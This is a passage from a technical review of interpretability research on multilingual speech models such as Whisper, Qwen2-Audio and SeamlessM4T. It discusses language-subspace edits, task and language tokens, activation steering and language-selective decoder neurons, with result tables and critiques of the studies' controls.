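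The controls rule out two simple explanations. Disturbing a random subspace by the same amount hardly lowered the probability of A, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the drop. The edit toward C lowered A as much as the edit toward B did, but it raised C by 0.19 and B by almost nothing, so B's earlier gain wasn't just a result of Whisper's prediction becoming less certain. The language that gains is therefore the one whose centroid the researchers inserted.

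In a further run, Yanuka and colleagues applied the edit toward B but supplied A's language token by hand. The transcript stayed in A, and its character error rate rose by only 0.02, or about two extra errors per 100 characters. If the edit had made Whisper turn a German clip into French text, the decoder could still produce the German words from the same edited vectors once it had the German token. Nearly all of the edit's effect on the transcript therefore came from changing the choice of language, and the conversion of audio to text was barely affected.

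### How much the subspace decides

Yanuka and colleagues conclude that the encoder's language subspace "determines" the language token, and that the token determines the language of the transcript. The second claim is well supported on these clips, since changing only the token brought the transcript back to A.

The first claim is too strong, because Whisper picked B for only 28% of the clips even after the edit set every audio frame to B's average coordinates in all 15 directions. A's token still had an average probability of 0.516, more than twice that of B's token.

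A's probability fell by 0.447 and B's rose by 0.201, so the other 0.246, or 55% of the loss, went to other tokens. Some of it may have gone to the more than 80 languages that Whisper has tokens for but that weren't used to build the subspace. For example, an edit toward Hindi might also raise Urdu, because the 15 directions may not separate the two. The paper doesn't break down the remaining probability, so this is only one possibility.

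Whisper could still get evidence for A from at least two sources. The first is the other 1,265 directions, which still contain the sounds of A. The decoder may use these to identify the language even when the 15 directions indicate B. The second is the silent frames after the speech. Their vectors took in information from the speech during the first 21 blocks, and the edit never changed them. An easy way to tell the two sources apart would be to edit the silent frames too. If Whisper then picked B much more often, the silent frames had been carrying part of the language estimate.

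The subspace has a strong and specific influence on the language token but does not determine it. If it did, the edit would nearly always have changed the token to B.

### The same edit in two phone recognizers

No language token affects the output of PhoneticXeus or the CTC output of POWSM, so both provide a second test. If the edit changes either output, it must do so through the encoder's own prediction of sounds.

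For each clip in language A, the researchers divided A's phonemes into those that B also has and those that B lacks. French, for example, has a "t" but lacks the "th" of English "think". They then measured recall, the share of phonemes that the model wrote correctly, before and after the edit. The edit covered the last three of POWSM's nine blocks and the last five of PhoneticXeus's 19. The test set had 2,890 clips across all 16 languages. The table's first row gives recall without an edit, and the other rows give the change from that baseline.

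| | POWSM, phonemes B lacks | POWSM, shared phonemes | PhoneticXeus, phonemes B lacks | PhoneticXeus, shared phonemes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall without an edit | 0.882 | 0.892 | 0.851 | 0.907 |
| Toward B | −0.777 | −0.229 | −0.728 | −0.182 |
| Toward B along one direction | −0.753 | −0.228 | −0.709 | −0.179 |
| To the mean of all centroids | −0.417 | −0.109 | −0.397 | −0.089 |
| Random subspace (larger of two runs) | −0.030 | −0.006 | −0.062 | −0.017 |

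POWSM lost 88% of its recall on the phonemes that B lacks and 26% on the shared ones. PhoneticXeus lost 86% and 20%, respectively. The edited transcripts were almost as long as the originals, so the models had mostly replaced phonemes rather than dropping them.

The replacement phonemes depended on the target language. The researchers counted phonemes that B uses but neither A nor C does. The edit toward B raised this count by 7.3 per 100 phonemes in POWSM's output and by 4.6 in PhoneticXeus's. The edit toward C changed it by at most 0.06, although it removed just as many of the phonemes that C lacks.

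A regression compares each phoneme with itself across edits, to test whether phonemes missing from the target language are just more fragile than shared ones. The vowel of English "bit", for example, also occurs in German but not in Spanish. If it were merely fragile, editing English toward German should harm it as much as editing English toward Spanish. When the target language lacked a phoneme, the odds of writing it correctly fell by an extra factor of 9.8 in POWSM and 11.5 in PhoneticXeus. For example, if POWSM's recall for a vowel were 75% after the edit toward German (odds of 3 to 1), dividing the odds by 9.8 would put recall at about 23% after the edit toward Spanish.

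Some of the loss might also come from notation, because the reference transcripts for two languages can use different symbols for the same sound. This was true of about 21% of the phonemes that the target language supposedly lacked. Yanuka and colleagues therefore reduced all symbols to their base letters and rescored the edits, which changed the losses by at most 0.02.

The edit ruined most of the distinctive sounds in the phone recognizers, but it raised Whisper's character errors by only 0.02 when the decoder had the right token. Whisper probably held up better because its decoder also had the token for A and could use its knowledge of A's words and spelling to correct doubtful sounds. The phone recognizers' outputs depended only on the encoder's vectors. It is hard to judge from finished words how much the edit disturbed the sounds inside Whisper's encoder.

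(The researchers also tried the edit on the speech generator CosyVoice3. It lost about half of its recall on the phonemes that B lacks. That figure leaves out four target languages, Korean, Vietnamese, Zulu and Kinyarwanda, for which the edit made the speech fall apart.)

### How many directions, and in which blocks

The seven leading directions are enough for a probe, which only has to tell the languages apart, but too few for steering. For example, if sixteen languages were points around a circle, two coordinates would distinguish them. If the points also differed in 13 other coordinates, moving a frame along only the first two would leave much of the old language's representation unchanged.

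But the table shows that moving frames along a single direction, the line from A's centroid to B's, gave 97% of the full effect. The leading seven directions are a compromise between all 16 languages, so they contain only part of the line between any two. A direction chosen for German and French, for example, contains all of the line between them. The number of directions therefore matters less than whether they include the difference between the two languages. To use the one-direction edit, the researcher must know both the speaker's language and the target language, while the 15-direction edit requires only the target.

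The effect of an edit also depends on which blocks are edited. Editing before block 5 of POWSM or block 11 of PhoneticXeus changed recall by at most 0.03. Adding all the early blocks to the chosen range increased the loss of distinctive phonemes by only 0.05 to 0.07 and damaged shared phonemes by a similar amount. Probe accuracy had levelled off by the middle of both networks, so the depth at which a probe can identify the language is a poor predictor of the depth at which an edit changes the output.

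No edit at a single block produced more than 75% of the full effect. Yanuka and colleagues take this to mean that the encoder recomputes its language estimate from block to block. If an edit at block 14 inserts French coordinates into German speech, block 15 can use the rest of the vector, which still represents the German sounds, to move the estimate part of the way back. An edit at the last block alone would avoid this correction, but it would come too late to affect how earlier blocks processed the sounds. The researchers therefore have to repeat the edit at every block to hold the estimate in place.

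This is also a reason to be careful with negative results. If a researcher removes language information at one block and the output stays the same, the next block might have restored it.

### Removing a language and imposing another

The tables include an ablation and a steering edit. The ablation moves every frame to the mean of all 16 centroids, which only removes what distinguishes German from Korean in the 15 directions. The steering edit moves every frame to language B's centroid, which also adds evidence for B.

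In Whisper, ablation lowered the probability of A by 0.276, about 60% of the drop from steering, to 0.687. Most of the probability stayed with the right language, even though the subspace no longer favoured it. In the phone recognizers, ablation caused a little over half as much loss as steering. These models seem to rely on the language estimate to produce A's distinctive sounds, so many of those sounds disappear when the estimate is removed, even without steering toward another language.

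The mean of 16 languages is a definite point that may be closer to some languages than to others, so it is not quite the same as no language. Text models show why this matters. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) compared ablation and steering in two small language models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each layer and pair of languages, the study searched the directions of large variation for the one that best separated the two languages. Steering added a multiple of the average gap between the languages along this direction.

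When Srivastav steered Qwen from English toward Chinese at layer 18, using a shift five times the average gap, 99.4% of the characters in its answers were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random shift of the same size. Ablation had a much weaker effect. On Chinese prompts, removing the direction from an early or middle layer left the output at its usual 89% Chinese characters. Only removing it from the last layer, 24, had a large effect, reducing the share to 17.6% and making the model write mostly in English. Llama's share fell similarly, from 93.4% to 26%.

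Srivastav concludes that the models store language with some redundancy and treat English as a default. The ablation results fit both ideas, but the last layer is an unreliable place to test them because steering there often made the models repeat themselves. Whisper might have the same default, since most of its training text was English. The Whisper results don't settle this because they include only the change for A and B, not which tokens gained when the researchers moved the frames to the mean.

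The steering strengths also differ. In most of Srivastav's fluent examples, the shift was two or three times the average gap between the languages. Yanuka and colleagues moved frames only to B's average, a shift of roughly one gap. Going further might raise Whisper's 28%, but the vectors would then look less like those of any real recording.

### Can an edit exaggerate its own importance?

According to several studies of text models, edits like these can mislead even when the output changes as predicted. One problem arises when researchers train the subspace to produce the change they are looking for. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examined distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the subspace of an activation vector that best switches the answer when copied from one input into another. On the CausalGym benchmark, copying the learned subspace typically changed the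 output two to three times as much as copying the whole vector.

Part of a vector can change the answer more than the whole vector does if the rest changes it in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, for small changes, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the answer by 10 points and one part moves it by 15, the rest must move it by −5. DAS finds such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the objective to target the effect of the whole vector, most of the excess disappeared.

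The speech subspace largely avoids this problem because it is computed from language averages and was not trained to change the output. It is "representation-only" in Tanyel and Ayvaz's terms. The effect did guide the choice of start block, but this is far weaker selection than training the directions themselves. In the phone recognizers, the results on the two groups of speakers agreed within 0.022.

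The speech study doesn't include their reference, copying the whole state, but Whisper's design gives a good idea of what the result would be. The decoder receives the audio only through the encoder's output. If a researcher replaced all 1,500 output vectors with those of a French recording, the decoder would do exactly what it does with that recording and give the French token its usual probability, about 0.96 on average. The subspace edit raised the probability of B's token by 0.201, roughly a fifth of that. The edit's effect is therefore not inflated, and the comparison is another reason to doubt that the subspace determines the token.

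### Answers by an unnatural route

An edit could also produce the expected answer through a mechanism that the model never uses on real input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how editing a subspace can activate a dormant pathway that changes the output as if the researcher had altered the intended feature. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. This shift can be harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate pathways that are normally inactive.

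The speech edit is unnatural because it gives every frame in a clip the same 15 coordinates, each an average over real French frames, while in real speech the coordinates vary from frame to frame. The centroids also come from particular collections of recordings, so moving a frame toward one may change its apparent recording conditions along with its language. Yanuka and colleagues note this problem for a related edit.

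Measuring how far the edited vectors are from natural ones would not show whether an edit worked by the wrong route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four text models. These pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an edit, so Liu and Chen could check whether a successful edit had depended on one. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance from the nearest natural activations was worse than chance at identifying the edits that had, which were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

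The random subspace doesn't resolve this objection. A random shift may fail simply because later layers ignore those directions, and that failure wouldn't show how the language edit succeeds. The edit toward C shows that the effect is specific to the target, but an effect produced through a hidden pathway could be specific too.

Other evidence makes a hidden pathway less likely. Liu and Chen found that the risk was greatest for trained edits. When they trained DAS on models with planted pathways that showed up in single neurons, 81 to 100% of its successful edits on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share reached about 30% on a grammar task, but only for a version of DAS barred from the directions most likely to contain the real signal.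 The speech edit is not trained and has no such restriction. Speech that mixes two languages also shifts the encoder's language estimate without any edit, and the recognizers then make similar errors.

Liu and Chen's test could be run on Whisper. A researcher would record each decoder neuron's range of activation on real French speech, shift the encoder's language estimate for German speech toward French, and limit every decoder neuron to its French range. If Whisper still picked French, the edit's effect would not depend on any single decoder neuron behaving abnormally. The test can miss pathways in which every neuron stays within its range but the combination is unusual. Liu and Chen do not yet have a reliable way to detect these pathways.

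### What the subspace leaves behind

Even if the edit works through the model's usual mechanism, the 15 directions may hold only part of the language information. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied this in four text models, using the same mathematics problems in eleven languages. They built a subspace from the language averages and removed it from the activations. In three of the models, the accuracy of a probe trained before the removal and then frozen fell from 100% to between 24% and 36%. A probe retrained on the edited activations was more than 99.7% accurate. The subspace held the information the frozen probe had been using, but the remaining activations still held enough to identify the language.

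A linear probe can hardly distinguish two languages that have exactly the same average vector. The probes probably still scored near-perfectly because Punglia and colleagues computed the averages on competition problems and tested the probes on grade-school problems, where the languages differed along slightly different directions. The same could happen in speech. The test clips for Whisper had new speakers but came from the same kinds of recordings used to compute the centroids, and on phone calls or broadcasts more of the language information might lie outside the subspace.

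Yanuka and colleagues don't report retraining a probe on the edited vectors, so their controls don't resolve this objection. It seems to apply, because A's token kept an average probability of 0.687 after the ablation. Whisper must have used evidence for A outside the 15 directions or in the silent frames.

As a stricter control than random directions, Punglia and colleagues also removed the directions in which activations vary most, chosen without language labels. In the same three models, this lowered the frozen probe's accuracy to between 19% and 36%, about as far as removing the language subspace did, while removing random directions had no effect. A random subspace is therefore a weak control, because most random directions have little influence on anything.

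The speech study has no control of this kind, but the edit toward a third language partly serves as one. That edit moves frames along the same influential directions and doesn't raise B's probability. General disruption therefore can't explain why the inserted language gains in either Whisper or the phone recognizers, though it might explain some of the 0.447 that A loses. To find out how much, a researcher could shift Whisper's frames by the same distance along the directions in which frames vary most within each language, and measure how far A's probability falls.

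## The language token and the task token: transcription, translation or neither

A user can change Whisper's output language by giving the decoder a language token that doesn't match the speech. The encoder's vectors stay the same, so any change in the text comes from the decoder. In experiments with mismatched tokens, Whisper often translates even when given the transcribe token, so the task token alone doesn't determine the task.

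### One German clip, four settings

For the earlier clip, "Das Wetter ist heute schön", the user can supply the German or the English token and ask for a transcript or a translation.

| Language token | Task token | Output |
|---|---|---|
| German | Transcribe | The German sentence |
| German | Translate | An English translation |
| English | Transcribe | Probably English, and often a translation |
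| English | Translate | Probably an English translation |

Whisper was trained for the first two settings. There don't seem to be published scores for German speech with the English token, so the last two rows are based on similar cases.

The closest evidence for the third setting comes from Mandarin. Peng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tested Whisper Large on conversations between bilingual speakers. On Mandarin utterances, it made 16.3 errors per 100 characters with the Mandarin token and 90.4 with the English token. On English utterances, it made 31.5 errors per 100 words with the English token and 93.1 with the Mandarin token. Results were similar on a second corpus, recorded in Singapore and Malaysia.

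Error rates this high show that Whisper mostly stopped writing the spoken language, but they don't show what it wrote instead. A perfect English translation of a Mandarin sentence shares almost no characters with the Chinese reference, so it scores as badly as nonsense. Peng and colleagues therefore read the outputs and found that, when an utterance mixed the two languages, Whisper often translated it into the language of the supplied token.

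Ma, Qian and colleagues (2024) tested the fourth setting in *Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning for Speech Translation* with Cebuano, a Philippine language that Whisper doesn't support. They gave Whisper large-v2 Cebuano speech with the English token and asked for a translation. The English text scored 10.0 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. That is a poor translation, but the score would have been close to zero if the English token had stopped Whisper from translating. German should score higher, since Whisper was trained on far more of it.

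### Translating into languages other than English

Whisper was trained to translate only into English. But Peng and colleagues noticed that it sometimes translated English speech into Mandarin when given the Mandarin token, and they tested whether they could deliberately use the tokens to make it translate into other languages.

The obvious combination is the translate token with the token of the target language. It failed, because Whisper wrote English whatever the language token. The transcribe token worked much better. For English speech and a German translation, the user supplies the German token and asks for a transcript. The table compares the two combinations with the best system in the paper that was trained on the language pair. (The paper's results table doesn't name the metric, but the scores appear to be BLEU.)

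| Translation from English | Translate token | Transcribe token | Best trained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into German | 0.4 | 18.1 | 32.4 |
| Into Russian | 8.8 | 12.8 | 20.0 |
| Into French | 0.8 | 13.1 | 23.1 |

These scores don't come from the tokens alone, because Peng and colleagues also restricted what Whisper could write. For Russian, they allowed only Cyrillic tokens. For German and French, they allowed only the most frequent 40% or 50% of the tokens found in text in that language. In related tests on other recordings, the restriction improved the results with the transcribe token too.

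The restriction probably also explains the 8.8 for Russian. With Latin letters ruled out, Whisper could not write ordinary English, and it produced some translation into Russian even with the translate token. German shares most of its alphabet with English, so the restriction must have left many English word pieces available, and the score stayed near zero. But a separate script does not guarantee success. On another set of recordings, the translate token worked tolerably for Mandarin but very poorly for Arabic.

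Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with Chinese as the target and speech in four languages, including German. They also trained Whisper's decoder further on 428 hours of English speech with Chinese translations, while keeping the encoder fixed. The scores are BLEU on Fleurs:

| Speech | Chinese and translate tokens | Chinese and transcribe tokens | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
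| English | 1.0 | 10.3 | 29.1 |
| French | 0.9 | 15.7 | 23.0 |
| German | 1.0 | 16.8 | 24.0 |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 15.9 | 19.2 |

Whisper's original training was designed to exclude German speech with Chinese text, yet two tokens were enough to make it produce a rough translation. The further training, on English speech alone, improved translation from French, German and Japanese by an average of 5.9 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that the encoder maps speech in different languages to similar vectors when the meaning is the same, so what the decoder learns from English carries over to other languages. The further training also made Whisper worse at translating into English.

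English speech had the lowest score before the further training, even though English is Whisper's strongest language, possibly because the original training paired English speech only with English text. It paired French and German speech with text in two languages, so the decoder had already learned to write more than one language from the same kind of audio.

### What the training data taught the tokens

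From correctly labelled transcription examples, the decoder could learn to write either in the language it receives from the encoder or in the language of the token, because the two always match. Only a mismatch between them can show which rule it learned, and the results of Peng and Ma favour the token. The decoder doesn't follow the token perfectly, but it couldn't score 16.8 BLEU for German into Chinese if it only transcribed the speech.

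The translate token is simpler, because the text that followed it in training was always English. Whisper could therefore learn to write English after this token, even when the language token, such as the one for German, favours words in another language.

Labelling mistakes strengthened this tendency. The correct output for the English speech mislabelled as Welsh was an English transcript, so these examples taught the decoder to write English after the translate token but not to translate.

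The opposite mistake would have produced the third setting in the German example. If the detector misidentified German speech as English and the video had English subtitles, the languages would have seemed to match, and Whisper would have been trained on German speech with the English token, the transcribe token and an English translation. The number of such examples is unknown, and Radford and colleagues may have removed some when they filtered out low-quality sources. But a few hundred hours of them could have trained Whisper to translate in this setting.

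The fourth setting could not arise this way, because no translation example had the English token. When Whisper translates Cebuano in that setting, it must be generalizing from other language tokens.

The comparison of the two OWSM models showed that translation data also changed the encoder, and other work suggests that English has a special role. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) studied models that connect a speech encoder to a text model. For each stretch of speech, it identified the text model's nearest tokens and checked whether they matched the spoken word, its translation, only its sounds, or a related word. According to Shim and colleagues, it found that Whisper-style encoders have an English-centred representation shared across languages, possibly because of translation training.

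Translation also seems to need deeper processing than transcription. *DecoderLens* (2023) passed the output of each encoder layer in Whisper Medium to the decoder and asked for a transcript or a translation of the same recordings. The information needed for transcription appeared in earlier layers than that needed for translation. This fits the retrieval results, in which translations matched best near the end of the encoder.

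OpenAI trained its later turbo model without translation data, so a user who asks it for a translation should expect text in the spoken language, even though the translate token still exists.

### How the tokens could affect each word

At every step of the decoder, cross-attention brings in the encoder's vectors, and self-attention brings in vectors from earlier positions in the output, including the language and task tokens. For one self-attention head, the information that reaches the current position is

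output = Σ_i a_i v_i, with a_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

The query q comes from the current position, and the key k_i and value v_i come from position i, which can be any position up to the current one. Queries and keys have d coordinates. The weight a_i determines how much of v_i the head adds. A head with a large weight on the language token could pass the choice of German to each new word. But a large weight alone doesn't show that it does, since later layers may not use what the head adds.

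The task token comes after the language token, so its vector takes in information about the language as it passes through the layers. Copying the vector at the task position from one run to another may therefore change the language as well as the task. Copying the vector at the language position can't transfer the task, because that vector never takes in information from the task token.

In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, EllenaR (2023) gave Whisper Tiny audio that was only padding. The decoder continued a supplied first word with words that often follow it, so it works as a weak language model. When EllenaR replaced the encoder's vectors for the first second of a clip with vectors from padding, the first two words disappeared from the transcript and the rest stayed the same. Each word evidently depends mostly on a short stretch of audio. The opening tokens are available at every step, which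 makes them well suited to keeping the language constant, but EllenaR did not vary them to test this.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, looked at when the decoder of Whisper large-v3 settles on a token. They converted its vectors after each layer directly into token probabilities, using 100 recordings in each of six languages. The probability of the token Whisper finally output stayed low until about layer 20 of 32, then rose sharply. The language may still be decided before layer 20. At layer 15, for example, the decoder might already favour thousands of German tokens over English ones without giving any single token a high probability. Adding up the probabilities of all the German tokens at each layer would be a better test of when the language is decided.

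The same study traced a different error to particular parts of the decoder. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase many times, for example when the speaker changes language. Replacing the cross-attention output in layer 23 with output from a normal recording stopped the repetition in 76% of 102 problem recordings. Changing just one of the 20 attention heads in layer 18 suppressed it by 78%. Changing self-attention had no measurable effect. The opening tokens reach the text through self-attention, so these results are limited evidence of how the tokens work, but they show that a single head can strongly affect the output.

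No published study appears to have patched or edited the vectors of Whisper's language and task tokens, but *Translation Heads* (2026), a study of text models, suggests a way to do it. The study treats translation as two subtasks, choosing the target language and preserving the sentence's meaning. To find the attention heads that matter most for each subtask, it compares prompts that differ in that subtask and copies the activity of single heads from one run to the other.

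A researcher could run Whisper on the German clip twice with the transcribe token, first with the German language token and then with the Chinese one. Copying the outputs of attention heads from the second run into the first would show which heads make the decoder write Chinese. If the decoder writes a Chinese translation of the clip, those heads change the language but keep the meaning. If it writes Chinese text unrelated to the clip, the edit has also damaged its use of the audio.

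### Steering a model into transcription

Qwen2-Audio has no task token, because the user writes an instruction instead. Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Speech-Language Models*, tested whether a direction in activation space could replace that instruction. They gave the model the same recordings with two sets of instructions. One set asked for a transcript in different words, and the other asked for something else, such as a summary or a translation. The task direction is the difference between the average activations at the last token of the prompt:

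r_task = mean after transcription instructions − mean after other instructions

Both sets use the same recordings, so the speakers, sounds and words should cancel out on average. To steer the model, the researchers add the direction to its activations at one layer:

new h = h + α × r_task

They used 300 recordings to compute the direction and searched for the layer and strength α that gave the fewest errors. Layers 10 to 16 worked best. The table shows the results for Qwen2-Audio. The Common Voice recordings are in English, French, Arabic, Hindi and Russian.

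| Input | Errors per 100 words, LibriSpeech | Errors per 100 characters, Common Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 239.9 | 159.7 |
| Audio and random direction | 196.7 | 178.1 |
| Audio and task direction | 8.35 | 39.5 |
| Audio and instruction | 4.18 | 28.6 |
| Audio, instruction and random direction | 4.31 | 29.7 |
| Audio, instruction and task direction | 3.75 | 25.7 |

Without an instruction, the model can't determine which task to perform on the recording, and a random direction of the same length doesn't help. The task direction makes it transcribe, but with twice as many errors on LibriSpeech as with an instruction. Using the task direction and an instruction together works best, and makes the result depend less on the instruction's wording.

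The random direction is a weak control because the researchers chose the layer and strength to suit the task direction. A direction for another task, such as summarizing, would be a stronger control. It should make the model summarize. If it also produced transcripts, the effect would not be specific to transcription.

The task direction seems to contain little information about the output language. When Baroudi and colleagues computed it from LibriSpeech alone, which is entirely English, the error rate on the five languages of Common Voice was 38.5, slightly lower than with the full set. If the direction also encoded English output, the error rate should have been much higher on the other four languages. So in this model, researchers can change the task without changing the output language, which is not possible with Whisper's translate token.

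The researchers got the best results by adding the direction at every position, including the audio positions. When they steered only the text positions, errors on LibriSpeech rose from 8.35 to 14.90. This is surprising, because changing the audio vectors could easily have damaged the words. The text positions probably take in the task direction from the audio positions through attention, which strengthens its effect.

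### Script as a third choice

Steering without an instruction caused two common errors. The model often carried on writing after the speech had ended, and it often wrote Russian or Arabic in Latin letters. The second error also occurred with an instruction, even though the instruction named the script. These outputs for a Russian clip show why it matters:

| Output | Relation to the speech | Language | Script |
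|---|---|---|---|
| Погода сегодня хорошая | Same words | Russian | Cyrillic |
| Pogoda segodnya khoroshaya | Same words | Russian | Latin |
| The weather is nice today | Translation | English | Latin |

The second output has the right words in the right language, but nearly every character counts as an error. The third has an equally bad error rate for a different reason.

Baroudi and colleagues therefore computed a separate script direction from text alone. They prompted the model to translate 30 written English sentences into the target language, then applied the resulting direction in addition to the task direction, with its own layer and strength. They tested it in Qwen2-Audio and in Phi-4-Multimodal, a smaller model from Microsoft. The table gives errors per 100 characters on Common Voice.

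| Method | Qwen2-Audio: Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Phi-4: Arabic | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 52.3 | 51.7 | 22.7 | 111.2 | 47.8 | 91.1 |
| Task direction | 68.1 | 73.3 | 32.0 | 101.4 | 72.4 | 179.8 |
| Instruction and task direction | 45.9 | 46.6 | 21.3 | 100.6 | 37.9 | 91.4 |
| Instruction, task and script directions | 40.5 | 44.1 | 21.2 | 102.4 | 36.7 | 62.2 |

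The largest gain was for Russian in Phi-4, where the task direction had not improved on the instruction. The script direction then removed 29.2 errors per 100 characters, largely by replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones. In Qwen2-Audio, the error rate for Russian barely changed, presumably because the model already wrote most of it in Cyrillic. The script direction didn't help Phi-4 with Arabic. Baroudi and colleagues attribute the poor Arabic results to the model's lack of support for the language, in which case changing the alphabet would do little to correct words the model can't recognize.

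The script experiments had no random-direction control, so some of the smaller gains, such as 1.2 points for Hindi in Phi-4, could come from the extra search for a good layer and strength. That search is unlikely to explain the gain of 29.2 points.

Whisper has no script token, and changing the language token can change the script in two ways. With the Chinese token, Whisper can translate German speech into Chinese, which changes both the language and the script. Editing the encoder toward Greek sometimes made Whisper spell out English speech in Greek letters, which changed only the script. A classifier that relies on the alphabet would count both as successful changes of language. To tell them apart, a researcher could convert the output to Latin letters and compare it with the words spoken, then separately score the output as a translation.

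## Neurons in the decoder that set the output language

Whisper's language token affects the words that follow it, so something in the decoder must carry that effect. Probes show where in the decoder the language can be read, but researchers have to edit neurons to find out which ones change the language of the text. They have done this in SeamlessM4T and Qwen2-Audio but apparently not yet in Whisper.

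### Language along Whisper's decoder

*Adapting Where It Matters* trained a linear probe on each of the 32 decoder layers of Whisper large-v2. Each probe classified the average of a layer's vectors over the sequence as English, German, Russian, Turkish or Chinese. The probes were right almost every time in layers 1 to 5 and 28 to 32, and about 93% of the time around layer 17. For ten languages outside Whisper's training data, such as Kinyarwanda and Frisian, accuracy was lower but also dipped in the middle layers.

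A probe can identify the language from the middle layers with 93% accuracy, compared with 20% for random guessing, so the paper's description of these layers as language-agnostic is too strong. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found something similar in six text models, where a probe identified the language with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embedding.

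The high scores in the early layers may have little to do with the speech. The paper doesn't specify which tokens the decoder received during probing, but in normal use they include the language token and the text written so far. A probe on layer 1 could identify Russian from Cyrillic tokens alone. Earlier work cited by Glazer and colleagues shows that Whisper's decoder encodes speaker traits, so the probe could also be using the speaker's voice.

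The dip is the basis for DAMA, a method of adapting Whisper to new languages. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. A correction's rank limits how complex it can be. The standard LoRA in the comparison used rank 64 in every layer. DAMA used ranks of up to 32 in the first and last layers and 8 in the middle layers, where it also froze half of each correction's two matrices. Across 18 low-resource languages, both methods had an average word error rate of 39.7%, but DAMA trained about a fifth as many weights.

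The middle layers therefore need little change for a new language, but the results don't show that changing them does harm. On the ten Common Voice languages, DAMA's error rate was 43.20%. It fell to 42.98% when the researchers trained the middle corrections in full and rose to 43.67% when they gave every layer the same rank. The paper reports no repeated runs, so differences this small could be due to chance. Giving the middle layers high ranks and the end layers low ranks would have been a more direct test.

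Sparing the middle layers also did little to preserve Whisper's existing abilities. Training all the weights on Kinyarwanda raised the error rate on English from 11.1% to 105.5%. Standard LoRA raised it to only 12.9% and DAMA to 12.6%, so nearly all of the protection came from keeping the corrections small.

### Overwriting neurons during transcription

Nakai and colleagues looked for neurons that control the output language in SeamlessM4T's text decoder. They recorded the decoder's activity during transcription rather than translation, because the output language varied in transcription but was always English in translation. They recorded at output steps 1, 6 and 11, again averaging over the positions up to each step.

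For each language, they ranked the neurons by average precision and took the top 1,000 and the bottom 1,000, since a very low score is also informative. During transcription, they set each of these 2,000 neurons to its median activity for the target language. For example, if a neuron's median is −0.2 for Chinese and 1.4 for German, they hold it at 1.4 to steer the transcription of Chinese speech toward German output.

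The researchers measured success by the share of output tokens in the target language's script (either Latin, or Chinese and Japanese characters). The table gives the steps at which they selected the neurons, not the steps at which they changed them.

| Speech | Target | Neurons from step 1 | From step 6 | From step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Japanese | 0.00% | 60.85% | 83.32% |
| German | Chinese | 0.00% | 74.96% | 85.81% |
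| French | Japanese | 0.00% | 65.34% | 86.76% |
| French | Chinese | 0.00% | 77.73% | 89.49% |
| Japanese | German | 0.10% | 89.28% | 95.43% |
| Japanese | French | 0.10% | 33.64% | 43.78% |
| Chinese | German | 0.55% | 91.69% | 95.58% |
| Chinese | French | 0.61% | 51.43% | 71.60% |

Changing random neurons, or neurons with mid-range average precision, never brought the share above 0.7%. These controls rule out that overwriting any 2,000 neurons would switch the script, but they probably disturb the model much less than editing strongly selective neurons does. A neuron that doesn't distinguish languages has about the same median for all of them, so replacing its value with the German median changes it less than it would change a strongly selective neuron. A control with edits of matched size would show how much of the damage to the text comes from the disturbance itself, though disturbance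 alone would hardly explain why German speech comes out in Chinese characters.

French was a much harder target than German. With Japanese speech, the French edit produced less than half as much Latin script as the German one. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that average precision undervalues neurons that French shares with Spanish, another of the five languages, even if those neurons help the decoder write French. German had no relative as close in the set.

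### Why neurons from the first step have no effect

Neurons from later selection steps have a stronger effect. For Chinese speech steered toward German, the share of Latin script was 56% with neurons from step 3, 87% from step 5 and 93% from step 7. For Japanese speech steered toward French, the shares were 4%, 20% and 34%.

Nakai and colleagues connect this with the text the decoder has already written. At the first step, the decoder has only the encoder's vectors and its opening tokens. By step 11, it also has ten tokens of German or Chinese, and neurons that respond to the language of this text could help the decoder continue in it.

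They also report that the most selective neurons shift from self-attention at step 1 to cross-attention at step 11, which they interpret as a change from encoder-driven to context-driven processing. This is weak evidence about the control neurons, because it comes from language-representation neurons that the researchers selected during translation into English, and they plot only German. In that task, self-attention reads English text whatever the speaker's language, so its neurons would likely become less selective as the text grows. In transcription, the text is in the speaker's language, so the same neurons might stay selective.

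The interpretation is also odd because, in a standard Transformer, the decoder's cross-attention takes its keys and values only from the encoder's output, and these stay fixed while the decoder generates text. The shift may therefore reflect self-attention neurons dropping out of the top 1,000 rather than cross-attention neurons becoming more selective.

A simpler explanation is the language tag that sets SeamlessM4T's output language. Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that such tags might add noise to the selection. If the tag is already in the decoder's input at step 1, neurons in the first self-attention layer take the same value for every German clip, because no audio has reached them yet. Suppose one of these neurons has a value of 0.31 after the German tag and 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27 after the other four. All the German clips would rank first, so the neuron would have a perfect average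 precision of 1, even though changing its value from 0.27 to 0.31 would hardly affect the output.

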